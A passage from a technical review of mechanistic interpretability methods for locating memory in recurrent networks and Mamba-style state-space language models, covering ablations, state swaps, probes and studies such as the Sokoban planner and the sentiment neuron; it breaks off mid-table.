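To test whether the slow activity could still come from within each cell, Vinograd and colleagues activated single slow neurons. They found slowly decaying activity in other slow neurons, even after excluding those within 50 micrometres of the target. Across eight mice, the strength of this influence accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly activity decayed along the line. This favours a contribution from the circuit, but the sample is small, and the spread of activity alone doesn't rule out that the targeted neurons hold the activity themselves and drive the others. Silencing the targeted neurons after the pulse would help to distinguish these explanations, because any neurons that depend on them should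 then fall silent too.

The researchers' simulations reproduced the measured persistence when synapses had a time constant of about 20 seconds, but not when transmission was fast. A synapse that slow would itself hold a trace of past activity, unlike the fixed weights of a trained network.

### Removing a pattern from the weight matrix

An experimenter can also remove one pattern of activity from everything the connections produce. If a is the pattern, scaled to length 1, and W is the connection matrix, the reduced matrix is

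Ŵ = W − a·(aᵀ·W)

Units can still drive one another through Ŵ, but their combined input never contains the pattern a. If the memory disappears, it depended on the connections producing that pattern.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, developed the theory for networks whose connections consist of a random part and a few structured patterns. Such a network's activity has few dimensions and can be inferred directly from its connections. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, asked whether ordinary trained networks also depend on only a few patterns. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on each of two tasks. In one, a context cue selects one of two noisy signals, and the network has to accumulate that signal and report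 whether its average is positive or negative. In the other, the network generates a sine wave.

Researchers first rebuilt the weight matrix from its largest components, adding one at a time. One network needed 88 of the 100 components to keep its error on the first task within four times the original. Adding components didn't always help. With 60, the network answered one kind of trial correctly, but adding the 61st slightly changed how its state moved near the start of the trial, which sent the state to the wrong endpoint.

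Krause and colleagues therefore ranked patterns by how far their removal shifts the network's next state. They measured this at more than 100 states along the trajectories the network normally follows, and called the patterns with the greatest effect operative dimensions. With these, 15 patterns were enough for the first task and 29 for the second. (These are patterns that the connections produce. For the patterns of activity that the connections respond to, the numbers were 27 and 41.)

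The equations help explain why so few operative dimensions are needed. The shift from removing a is proportional to the size of aᵀ·W·r, where r is the units' current output. It is largest when a points in the same direction as W·r, the total input from the connections, and zero when a is at right angles to it. The operative dimensions are therefore the main patterns in the input that the units receive. Since fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in these networks' activity, only a few operative dimensions should be needed.

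The rest of the matrix may still matter in states that the network rarely visits, such as those it enters after a nudge. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that their reduced networks are guaranteed to match the original only at the sampled states. The sampled states also determine which function the operative dimensions support. Dimensions from trials in one context worked poorly in the other, whereas those from trials with one choice worked fairly well for the other, so the networks seem to use different parts of the matrix to accumulate evidence in each context.

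Removing a pattern doesn't distinguish memory kept by units from memory kept by connections. If we treat the full update matrices of networks A and B as W and remove the pattern (1, 1), both networks lose the cue after one step. The removal also gives each unit in network B a new self-connection of −0.475 and each unit in network A a new connection of −0.475 from the other unit. In a leaky network, where W excludes the leak, removing a pattern doesn't affect the memory each unit keeps through its leak. But W may contain self-connections, so the experimenter still has to check whether the removed pattern was spread over many units or confined to one.

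### Swapping stored states

In a swap, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes to match the first input, the copied part contained the information and the output used it. Copying the whole state at the end of the delay must have this effect in any network with a recurrent memory, so only partial swaps can show where the information is held.

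To learn what preserves the information, the experimenter has to swap values during the delay and keep recording afterwards. In the two linear 20-unit networks, every unit is at zero on right trials, so giving one unit its right-trial value during a left trial has the same effect as briefly ablating it. An uncoupled unit keeps the new value, while the all-to-all network overwrites it on the next step. If the old value returns, the result is still ambiguous, as it is after a nudge, because the swapped unit may only be copying another unit that holds the memory alone.

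Csordás and colleagues swapped hidden states in their GRUs after the network had read the whole sequence, so their results concern where and how it stored the tokens. Because a token might not be stored in whole units, they trained a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. They then tried to replace the tokens at chosen positions by swapping only the coordinates for those positions. In a second version, each group of coordinates represented a pair of neighbouring tokens.

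| Share of edited sequences repeated correctly | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of coordinates for single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap of coordinates for pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit based on magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Both kinds of swap failed in the smallest networks, although these networks repeated at least 95% of unedited sequences correctly. The swaps failed because each token had much the same direction in the hidden state wherever it occurred, and its magnitude encoded its position. The number 0.372 can store the digits 3, 7 and 2 in a similar way. No separate part of the number contains only the second digit, but subtracting 0.02 changes that digit from 7 to 5. The experimenters made the equivalent edit by adding the difference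 between two token vectors, scaled for the position. When they removed most of the scaling's flexibility in the 64-unit network, accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

Gradually closing gates produce these different magnitudes. To repeat the sequence, the network first outputs the token with the largest magnitude. It then receives that output as its next input and uses it to remove the token from the state, which exposes the next one. For this reason, linear probes could not read the whole sequence at once from the 64-unit networks. An experimenter who relied on such a probe, or on swapping coordinates, could conclude that the state had lost tokens the network could still reproduce.

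The magnitude edit also worked in the large networks, which store positions in separate coordinates. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit's adjustable scaling can imitate these networks' sharper gates closely enough. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the network normally uses the representation the edit was based on. Failed swaps are also hard to interpret, because the search for coordinates may have missed the right ones. The researchers checked this by running the search on small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, where it succeeded.

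The right coordinates to swap can also change during the delay. In the mechanism Karuvally and colleagues proposed, each stored item moves to the next group of coordinates at every step, so a swap at a fixed location would replace a different item depending on the step. To test this mechanism, an experimenter would have to move the swap along with the item, much like following a cue down the 20-unit chain.

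### Interventions in a time window

Ablating a unit during only part of the delay can show when that unit matters. A loss that grows with the length of the ablation, as in the linear all-to-all network, suggests that other units rely on the ablated one.

*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, combines such windowed ablations with a linear description of the network at successive moments. The method calculates the Jacobian along the network's trajectory, which gives a map of effective connectivity that changes over time. The diagonal entries describe each unit's effect on itself, as they do at a fixed point.

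The method recovered the important circuits with high precision in synthetic tasks where the researchers knew the mechanism in advance. They also applied it to anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's recordings from the visual system, and found that one class of inhibitory cell was involved in responses to unexpected stimuli. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, a 2025 paper on what appears to be an earlier version of the method, examined networks that had to store a switchable state. It reports that the circuit maintaining the memory was dominated by recurrent excitation and stayed stable when the context changed, while a separate gating circuit reorganised. This makes it plausible that the circuit held the memory, though excitation between units doesn't by itself show that they would forget without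 it.

The two parts of the method can compensate for each other's weaknesses. If one unit holds another's gate near 1, the Jacobian entry for that connection is small, but ablating the first unit for a few steps would reveal the dependence. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) addresses the same problem in models of a simulated zebrafish by averaging the Jacobian over 11 states. Averaging makes saturated units less likely to hide a connection, but it no longer shows which connections matter at a particular moment of a delay.

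### A plan in a Sokoban network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these interventions to analyse a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network has three LSTM layers of 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The connections are convolution kernels, small sets of weights that link each square to its neighbours in the same way everywhere on the board.

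Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Most represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the player will later move in that direction from there. Kernels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along a path, erasing the path.

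The researchers tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next by setting their previous values to zero and letting the network recompute them from a single observation. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Resetting the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while resetting 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The intervention is nearly the reverse of the cutting test, because it leaves the connections in place and deletes what a channel has kept, along with what the channel would have sent to others. Since the board stays visible throughout, the network can rebuild part of the plan, which it couldn't do with a cue that had disappeared.

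As expected, editing the stored plan by changing the box and player channels made the network take a different action in 88.1% of attempts. Changing only the box channels worked in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a linear probe. The probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

Changing the kernels showed what the connections contribute. In a level with two equally good paths, the network normally suppresses one, but both stayed active after the researchers deleted the kernels between the "down" and "right" box channels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, it could stabilise longer paths and solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks trained from different starting points.

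Whether single units hold the plan depends on what counts as a unit. Many extension kernels connect a channel to itself at a neighbouring square. These are self-connections if the unit is the whole channel, so the cutting test leaves them in place, but they are connections between units if each square of each channel is a unit. An experimenter could test the second case by waiting until a path is complete, freezing the gates and then cutting the kernels between squares for a few steps. If the path remained, the kernels would have been needed to build it but not to keep it. The effect of strengthening the kernels suggests that at least the longer paths would fade.

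## Channels, heads and gates in state-space language models

The units in a Mamba language model are channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2, each with its own gate Δ. The numbers stored within a layer never mix directly, so if we take the gates as given, every memory in a single layer is held by a single unit. Stored numbers can still affect one another across layers.

### Routes between stored numbers

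*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps inside a Mamba layer. A projection forms weighted sums of the layer's inputs. A short convolution then takes a learned weighted sum of each channel's last few values, usually four. The layer uses the result to compute Δ, B and C and to update its state, which it reads out through C. A final projection mixes the channels' outputs, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream, a running vector that all later layers read.

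The convolution has its own small memory, which holds each channel's last three inputs. Like a chain of three units, it drops the oldest input at every step, so it can't bridge a long delay.

Through these routes, the state of one layer influences later layers but not earlier ones. A later layer can influence an earlier one only when the model writes a token and then reads it as input. So while the model reads a given text, two stored numbers can't keep renewing each other as the units of network B do. A later layer can copy a value before it fades in an earlier one, but this copying ends at the last layer. Between copies, a value lasts only as long as its own channel or head retains it.

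One stored number can also help maintain another through the gates. Suppose the output of a channel in layer 1 keeps Δ small for a channel in layer 2 that stores a cue. As in an LSTM, the cue counts as unit-held if we replay the recorded gate and circuit-held if we let the layer recompute it. The two versions of the test always agree in the first layer, because its gates depend only on the latest few tokens.

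### Updates that mix stored numbers

Gated DeltaNet, which replaces Mamba in some hybrid models, does mix numbers within its state. Each head stores a matrix S and updates it by

S(t) = α(t)·S(t−1)·(I − β(t)·k(t)·k(t)ᵀ) + β(t)·v(t)·k(t)ᵀ

The head computes all the other quantities from its current input. The key k is a unit-length vector that works like an address, and v is the value to store there. The gate α shrinks the whole state, β sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one, and I is the identity matrix. The term −β·k·kᵀ does the mixing by subtracting what the state already holds under k before the head writes the new value.

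Suppose α = β = 1, the key is (0.6, 0.8) at every step of the delay, and a left and a right trial differ by (1, 0) in one row of S. After one step the difference is (0.64, −0.48), so the second number depends on the first. Further steps leave the difference unchanged because it no longer has a component along the key to subtract. If we cut the influence between the two numbers from the start, the first shrinks to 0.64 of its value at each step, and about 0.01% of it remains after 20 steps.

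The memory is therefore circuit-held if each stored number counts as a unit, but unit-held if the whole head does, because heads in the same layer don't mix. Rotating the coordinates so that one lines up with the key would remove the mixing between stored numbers within a head, but only for that key. The key changes from token to token in a text, so no single choice of coordinates removes the mixing at every step.

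### How a probe picks units in Mamba

Jiang and Zhang tested whether the units a probe picks out are the ones a trained Mamba relies on. They studied what they call the state sink. Transformers often direct much of their attention to the first token of a text. Similarly, Δ in Mamba tends to be unusually large at the marker that begins a text and at newlines. Since a large Δ overwrites the state, these tokens may help to clear it.

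The layer computes Δ with the function softplus(s) = ln(1 + eˢ), which turns any number into a positive one. The probe uses the input, s. For each unit (a channel or head), Jiang and Zhang averaged s over each of several classes of token, including start markers, newlines and punctuation, in 30 Wikipedia documents. They then subtracted the unit's average over other tokens. A unit is a specialist for a class if the difference exceeds 0.5 for that class alone, and a dual unit if it exceeds 0.5 for exactly two classes.

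The threshold of 0.5 is meant to mark the point where a gate is "on", because softplus(0.5) is 0.97. But the probe applies this threshold to a difference, so a unit whose softplus input rises from −4 to −3 also qualifies as a specialist, although its Δ rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. With a = −1, that unit would still keep 95% of its state at that token, so a specialist doesn't necessarily clear its memory.

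In Mamba-1, 19% to 29% of channels were specialists for the start marker, and the share grew with model size. In Mamba-2, only 5% to 8% of heads were specialists, while up to 35% were dual. The top tenth of units on each of four other measures of the state sink overlapped with the specialists by only 7% to 15% (units in both sets divided by units in either). Chance would give about 5%, and Jiang and Zhang had predicted more than 40% for at least three of the four measures.

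One of these measures estimates how much of the state is retained, and another how often the value used to compute Δ is high. The two had a correlation of about −0.44 across heads in the two larger Mamba-2 models, as we would expect if a large Δ erases the state. Across Mamba-1 channels, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.20. A likely reason for the difference is that a Mamba-1 channel contains both fast and slow coordinates, so a single number describes retention less well for a channel than for a Mamba-2 head.

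### Removing channels and heads

Jiang and Zhang remove a unit by setting to zero the branch that multiplies its output. Because this branch doesn't control retention, the unit keeps its state, but the rest of the model can no longer read it.

They measured the damage as an increase in loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 1 nat means that this probability has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. A rise of 0.16 nats means it has fallen by 15%, and a rise of 7.3 nats means it has fallen almost 1,500-fold.

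In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model, removing the start-marker specialists raised the loss on the next eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than removing the same number of random channels. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.13 nats on Wikipedia text and 1.64 nats on the Pile, a more varied collection. At the level of channels, the probe finds units that these predictions depend on.

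Setting the branch's input to one instead of zero increased the difference to between 20 and 32 nats. Jiang and Zhang consider this consistent with an effect through Mamba's selection mechanism, but the branch doesn't set Δ. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats. A model with a loss above 20 typically gives the correct token far less probability than an even guess would, so abnormal activity probably accounts for much of the damage.

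For Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang compared the specialists with the same number of the most active heads. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads and the two sets shared 13, about as many as two random sets of that size would share. The table shows how much more the loss increased, in nats, when each set was removed than when random heads were removed.

| Heads removed | 1.3B, after the start marker | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, after the start marker | 2.7B, newlines |
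|---|---|---|---|---|
| All specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| All the most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only heads in both sets (11 or 13) | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists not in the other set | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active heads not in the other set | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The second set did at least as much damage as the specialists in every column, so the probe had missed other important heads. Jiang and Zhang conclude that a single probe recovers only one of the possible circuits.

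However, the few shared heads are unusually important. On tokens after the start marker in the larger model, removing the 241 unshared heads among the most active did no more damage than removing random heads. In the smaller model, when the 11 shared heads stayed in place, removing the specialists did less damage than removing random heads. The table is therefore good evidence that each probe misses important heads, but weaker evidence that the model contains two complete circuits for the same job.

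Dual heads show that similar gate activity doesn't imply a similar role. Their average activity at start markers and newlines pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of about 0.9, where 1 means identical). But the cosine was just as high for heads that respond to three or more classes, and it was 0.82 to 0.86 for random heads. Removing the dual heads from the larger model improved its predictions of newlines by 0.87 nats, while removing the specialists worsened them by 7.5 nats. Removing both worsened them by 9.4 nats, more than the two separate effects combined.

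### Changing the gate or the output

Jiang and Zhang also left the heads' output in place and changed only the number that the probe reads. In Mamba-2, setting this number to zero or to its median changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

These interventions differ greatly in severity. When the number from the input is zero, a learned bias keeps Δ at a constant value, so the head still writes, retains and passes on information. The result shows that these predictions hardly depend on Δ varying with the input in these heads, but not that the heads' stored state is unimportant.

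The delay is also very short for the tokens after the start marker. A head that keeps 98% of its state per step has 85% left after eight steps, and one that keeps 95% has 66%, so even a clear change in retention has little time to take effect. But newlines occur throughout a text, and changing Δ made little difference there either. This agrees with Kousar and Zia's test on a small Mamba model, in which B and C mattered more than changes in Δ.

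In Mamba-1, the corresponding intervention set Δ itself to zero, including the bias. A channel with Δ = 0 keeps its old state exactly and writes nothing new. Since the state starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the channel can pass on only what the current input sends directly to its output. The intervention deletes the channel's whole memory, which would explain why it did almost as much damage after the start marker as suppressing the output. Setting Δ to zero raised the loss by 3.02 nats in the smaller model and 1.71 in the larger one, compared with 3.97 and 1.87 for suppressing the output.

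Setting Δ to its median in Mamba-1 raised the loss after the start marker by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats. The apparent contrast between channels and heads may therefore come partly from the choice of intervention. Jiang and Zhang point out that the operations differ. They added the comparison while revising the paper, so it wasn't in their preregistered plan.

### Retrieving a fact after a thousand tokens

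In the retrieval test, which involves a longer delay, the model reads 1,024 tokens that contain one fact and has to reproduce that fact at the end. Jiang and Zhang ran 30 trials, with the fact at three different depths in the text. They counted a trial as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token.

The largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models succeeded in all 30 trials when intact, but in none without their start-marker specialists. Their average loss on the answer rose from at most 0.10 nats to about 9, so the choice of threshold matters little. Both models still succeeded in every trial without a random set of the same size, but this control used only one random draw.

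A stricter control removed the non-specialist units with the strongest gate activity. Mamba-2 still succeeded in every trial, so strong gate activity alone can't explain why it fails when the specialists are removed. Mamba-1 failed in every trial. Many different sets of its channels seem to be necessary for retrieval, so there is no particular reason to think the specialists hold the fact.

Even in Mamba-2, the test doesn't show that the specialist heads store the fact, because Jiang and Zhang suppressed them throughout the text, which could have disrupted writing the fact, keeping it or reading it back. Suppressing them only between the fact and the question would leave their stored state in the first affected layer unchanged, though later layers would receive different inputs. If retrieval still failed, some later layer would probably depend on these heads to preserve its own stored information.

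Jiang and Zhang suspect that the results for heads are less clear because many channels share one Δ, so overlapping sets of heads may share the work. They combined Mamba-1's channels into random groups of up to 64, and the share of specialists stayed near 29%, far above Mamba-2's 5%, so larger units alone don't explain the difference. But large random groups mostly reflect the average of their layer, which makes them a poor substitute for heads that a model has learned to use. The two models also differ in state size and training data.

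Even in the intact models, retrieval collapsed beyond 2,048 tokens, the training length. LongMamba, a 2025 method that Jiang and Zhang cite, extends the range over which retrieval works by filtering out some tokens, without retraining the model. This makes sense because Mamba's memory decays as the sum of Δ grows, and a token that is filtered out adds nothing to that sum.

### Facts stored as patterns

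Koren and colleagues asked how Mamba stores many facts at once. In their task, the model reads pairs of tokens such as "A 6 B 3" and must answer "3" when "B" comes up again. They analysed a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates or nonlinearities, whose state never fades:

h(t) = h(t−1) + x̂(t)·B(t)ᵀ

The convolution combines each token with the one before it, so x̂ contains both the key and its value. B represents the key. When the key appears again, C represents it in the same way, and multiplying the state by C retrieves the value.

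The stored numbers are hard to read one at a time because each can combine parts of several items. Suppose a channel with two state coordinates stores 1 under the key (0.8, 0.6) and −1 under the key (−0.6, 0.8). Its state is the sum of the two patterns, (1.4, −0.2). Neither coordinate is a stored value, but the dot product of the state with each key gives exactly 1 and −1. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes these results to −0.12 and −0.16, so the ablation damages both items.

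Large models can't give every token a key at right angles to all the others, so they use keys that are nearly at right angles, which causes small retrieval errors. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a data structure that stores items at addresses computed from their keys. In a trained linear model, the state looked random, but when they projected it onto the vocabulary with the model's own weights, they got a table with high values in the cells that pair a key with its stored value.

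They also derived how large the state has to be. For one question per text, the predicted accuracy is approximately

Φ(√(N·D/(F + N)) − √(2·ln V))

where N is the number of state coordinates per channel, D the size of the token vectors, F the number of facts and V the size of the vocabulary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 tokens, 16 facts and N = 16, the formula gives 84% accuracy at D = 45, and 32 facts require D = 67. In models with several layers, accuracy depended on N multiplied by the number of layers, so the layers act together like one larger store.

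The formula fitted simplified models well, and it fitted full Mamba models after an adjustment that Koren and colleagues chose by trial and error. They reported the best of several training runs, so the results show what a model can store rather than what it usually learns to store. The theory does not cover forgetting, because the state in the simplified models never fades.

An item spread over many coordinates in this way is still held by individual units rather than by the connections between them. In the example, no coordinate affects another, so each would keep its part of both items even if we cut every influence between units. Being unable to read an item from a single unit is therefore not evidence that a circuit holds the memory.

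How the state fades also affects such a code. In a Mamba-2 head, all coordinates fade at the same rate, so all items fade together. If both coordinates keep half their value, the answers shrink to 0.5 and −0.5. In a Mamba-1 channel, coordinates can fade at different rates, which distorts the answers. If the first coordinate keeps half its value and the second keeps all of it, the answers become 0.44 and −0.58.

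Storing these pairs requires the convolution. A simplified model had almost perfect recall with a convolution two tokens long and failed completely without one. The convolution holds the key only until the value arrives on the next step, and the recurrent state then holds the pair.

### Slow channels and factual recall

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained models on 672 facts, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". A Mamba layer's output at the last token is a sum with one term for each token so far. Each term depends on what that token added to the state, how much of it the state retained, and how the layer reads the state at the last token. The experimenters set the terms for chosen tokens to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time.

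In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2, blocking the subject of the sentence ("Beats Music") clearly lowered the probability of the right answer when the blocked layers were somewhat past the middle of the model. Blocking the subject only in the third of channels with the slowest learned decay had much the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it only in the third with the fastest decay made little or no difference.

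Deleting only what a channel has carried from one part of the text is closer to a test of memory than removing a head is. Channels in a layer don't mix, so the slow ones probably keep information about the subject by themselves. However, the delay in such short prompts is only a few tokens, and later layers may hold more copies of the information.

Endy and colleagues also sorted the channels by their fixed decay parameter a, ignoring Δ. A coordinate with a = −1 keeps 61% of its value at Δ = 0.5, while one with a = −4 keeps 96% at Δ = 0.01. Some "fast" channels may therefore retain more than some "slow" ones. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head have the same a, so sorting channels by a sorts whole heads.

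When the experimenters stopped the last token from using its own contribution in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, and they have no explanation yet. They also found that GPT-2 relied strongly on information from the first token, while the Mamba models did not. The Mamba result makes it less likely that the state-sink units matter because they store the start marker itself, although the two studies used different texts and tasks.

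### Layers and directions in the residual stream

*Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* reported that the task affects which layer a linear probe can read a model's tracked state from. On parity, where the model must output whether the number of ones so far is odd, the answer became readable late in Mamba and recurrent networks, and more gradually in transformers. On tracking the depth of nested brackets, the answer became readable almost at once in transformers and built up over several layers in Mamba. The paper attributed the reversal to the kind of computation each task requires.

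*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), the revised version, keeps the observation but drops the explanation. A network can update bracket depth one step at a time, just as it can parity. Jiang also made predictions for three new tasks before training the models, and none of the predictions held for both Mamba and the transformer.

The revision also corrects a result about pretrained Mamba. In the first version, Jiang had found no single direction of activity whose removal disrupted the bracket task. But a Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream, and Jiang had applied the probe to one quantity and altered another. When Jiang used the same quantity for both, removing one direction after layer 19 (layers are numbered 0 to 23) reduced accuracy above chance by 46%. Removing one after the last layer, where the probe was most accurate, reduced it by less than 1%.

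Even a correct test of this kind doesn't show whether the model needs the information. Suppose a model stores a bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing that copy makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read the second. In a small Mamba trained on parity, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% with a new probe afterward.

Jiang therefore removed one direction after another until a new probe did no better than chance or the number of directions reached a limit. In the pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba, removing a single direction in the last layer had lowered accuracy on parity by only 0.02%. Removing about 255 of the 768 directions in one of the last two layers eliminated 89% of the accuracy above chance, compared with about 1% for random directions. New probes still decoded parity with 64% accuracy, so the removal was incomplete.

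The results varied between training runs. In one small Mamba, removing 23 directions reduced the probe's accuracy to chance without affecting the model's answers. The answer presumably survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

All these probes read the residual stream at the current token, not the state that a Mamba layer carries from one token to the next. They show where the model has worked out an answer, but not where it has kept the information behind it. One of Jiang's experiments gives some evidence about the recurrent state. On parity, copying the residual stream at one token from one input to another, just before the last layer, restored 97.5% of the model's preference for the first input's answer. The last layer's recurrent state still came from the second input, so it must have contributed little.

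Parity is also hard for Mamba. Earlier work that Jiang cites shows that a linear recurrent network with only positive eigenvalues can't solve it, and Mamba's retention factors can shrink a stored bit but never flip its sign. On parity sequences three times as long as those in training, Mamba reached 77% accuracy and an LSTM reached 100%. Retraining Mamba without its short convolution lowered its accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on parity and 12.6 on a task that combines permutations, but had no significant effect on the bracket-depth task.

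Mohan and colleagues (2026), whom Jiang and Zhang cite, identified bottlenecks in groups of directions like these and used them to steer state-space models. However, a model may not store information in the places where steering works well.

### The unit that each result supports

The experiments support different units of analysis, partly because they measure different things.

| Evidence | Unit it supports |
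|---|---|
| Removing start-marker specialists in Mamba-1 | Sets of channels, for the tokens just after the marker |
| Removing start-marker specialists in Mamba-2 | Overlapping sets of heads, with a few heads of special importance |
| Recall as hashing | Patterns across a layer's whole state |
| Blocking slow channels | The channel in Mamba-1 and the head in Mamba-2 |
| Removing directions from the residual stream | A group of many directions in one layer |
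| The update rule of Gated DeltaNet | The head |

Only the slow-channel experiment directly examines what a layer has carried from an earlier token. None of these studies cut the influences between layers during a delay. To do so in Mamba, an experimenter could record Δ, B and the layer inputs on a left and a right trial, then replay their averages across the two trials in every layer until the go signal. If the states still differed, the channels or heads would have kept that difference without help from other layers.

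## Conflicting answers about the same memory

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups studied how recurrent networks track whether a review is positive or negative, and their findings seemed to conflict. The first group found the sentiment in a single unit. The second described it as a position along a line in the whole hidden state. The third found that a classifier did almost as well without the unit the first group had found.

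### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then ran the network on IMDB film reviews and trained a simple classifier on its cell values at the end of each review. The classifier was right 92.88% of the time using all 4,096 values, while a threshold on one unit was right 92.30% of the time. They took this to mean that the unit contained almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

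They also held this unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were positive or negative to match, although some negative ones contained positive sentences. This shows that the unit influences the output, but not that it can keep a value, because they set its value at every step.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of network, including LSTMs and GRUs, directly on sentiment labels from three sets of reviews. They analysed the best network of each kind for each set. With blank input, each network had about 500 slow points, which lay along a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, so the position on the line worked as a running count.

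In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words each. By the end of an average 175-word review, the slowest mode would still have about 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17% each. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) cites this account, along with an earlier extension to texts with N possible labels, for which the attractor has N − 1 dimensions.

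Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, studied the network that Radford and colleagues had released. They trained new classifiers on its final cell values, with and without the sentiment unit, and measured the classifiers' accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Values given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
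|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these did better than the sentiment unit alone. However, they withheld the unit only from the classifier. The network had read every review with the unit working, so the other units could have picked up the sentiment from it. Their experiment tests which units the sentiment can be read from at the end, but it doesn't determine what kept it there.

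It is also unclear how long this network remembers sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell to 52%. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten extra words reduced accuracy to 50%. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as tracking local sentiment. In OpenAI's post about the work, *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the researchers suspected that the model struggled to remember information over hundreds to thousands of steps. Each step is one byte, so a 175-word review takes close to a thousand steps.

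### A test that would decide

The networks differed enough that they may well store sentiment differently, which could explain part of the disagreement. One learned to predict bytes, and the others learned to classify reviews from whole words. On IMDB, Maheswaranathan and colleagues' LSTM was 86.93% accurate, about six percentage points below the classifier built on the byte-level network.

Both accounts could be true of the same network. An LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.999 has a time constant of about 1,000 steps by itself. If the other units copy this cell, their activity rises and falls with it, so a search for slow points would find a line that runs through many units even though only one holds the memory. The eigenvectors of the slowest mode could show this, because the right eigenvector would have large entries for all the units that follow the cell, while the left one would be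 concentrated on the cell itself. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated both vectors but used them to study the effects of words and the direction of the line.

An experiment on the released byte-level network could settle the matter for that network. The experimenter would give it two texts that open with a favourable or an unfavourable sentence and continue with the same neutral passage. During the neutral passage, the experimenter would make two separate interventions:

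- Replay to the sentiment cell the average of its gates and incoming values across the two texts, and check whether the cell still differs between them at the end.
- Hold the sentiment cell at its average across the two texts, and train a new classifier to read the opening's sentiment from the other units.

If the difference survives both interventions, the network has two separate memories. If it survives only the first, the cell holds the sentiment and the other units depend on it. If it survives only the second, the cell copies a memory held by the other units, and showing how they hold it would require a further cut among them. If it survives neither, the cell and the other units depend on each other to maintain the memory. Each intervention should also start at several points in the passage, since the sentiment may take time to reach the cell.

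### Five networks, four tests

Similar disagreements appear in the five small linear networks, whose workings we know exactly. The table uses a delay of 19 steps, the longest the chain can bridge, so some values differ slightly from the earlier ones for 20 steps. The cue sets every unit to 1 and the output is the average of all units, except in the chain, where the cue sets only unit 1 and the output is unit 20. The percentages show how much of the intact network's signal reaches the output.

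| Network | Connections between units cut during the delay | One unit removed from the start through the readout | One unit removed at the readout only | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
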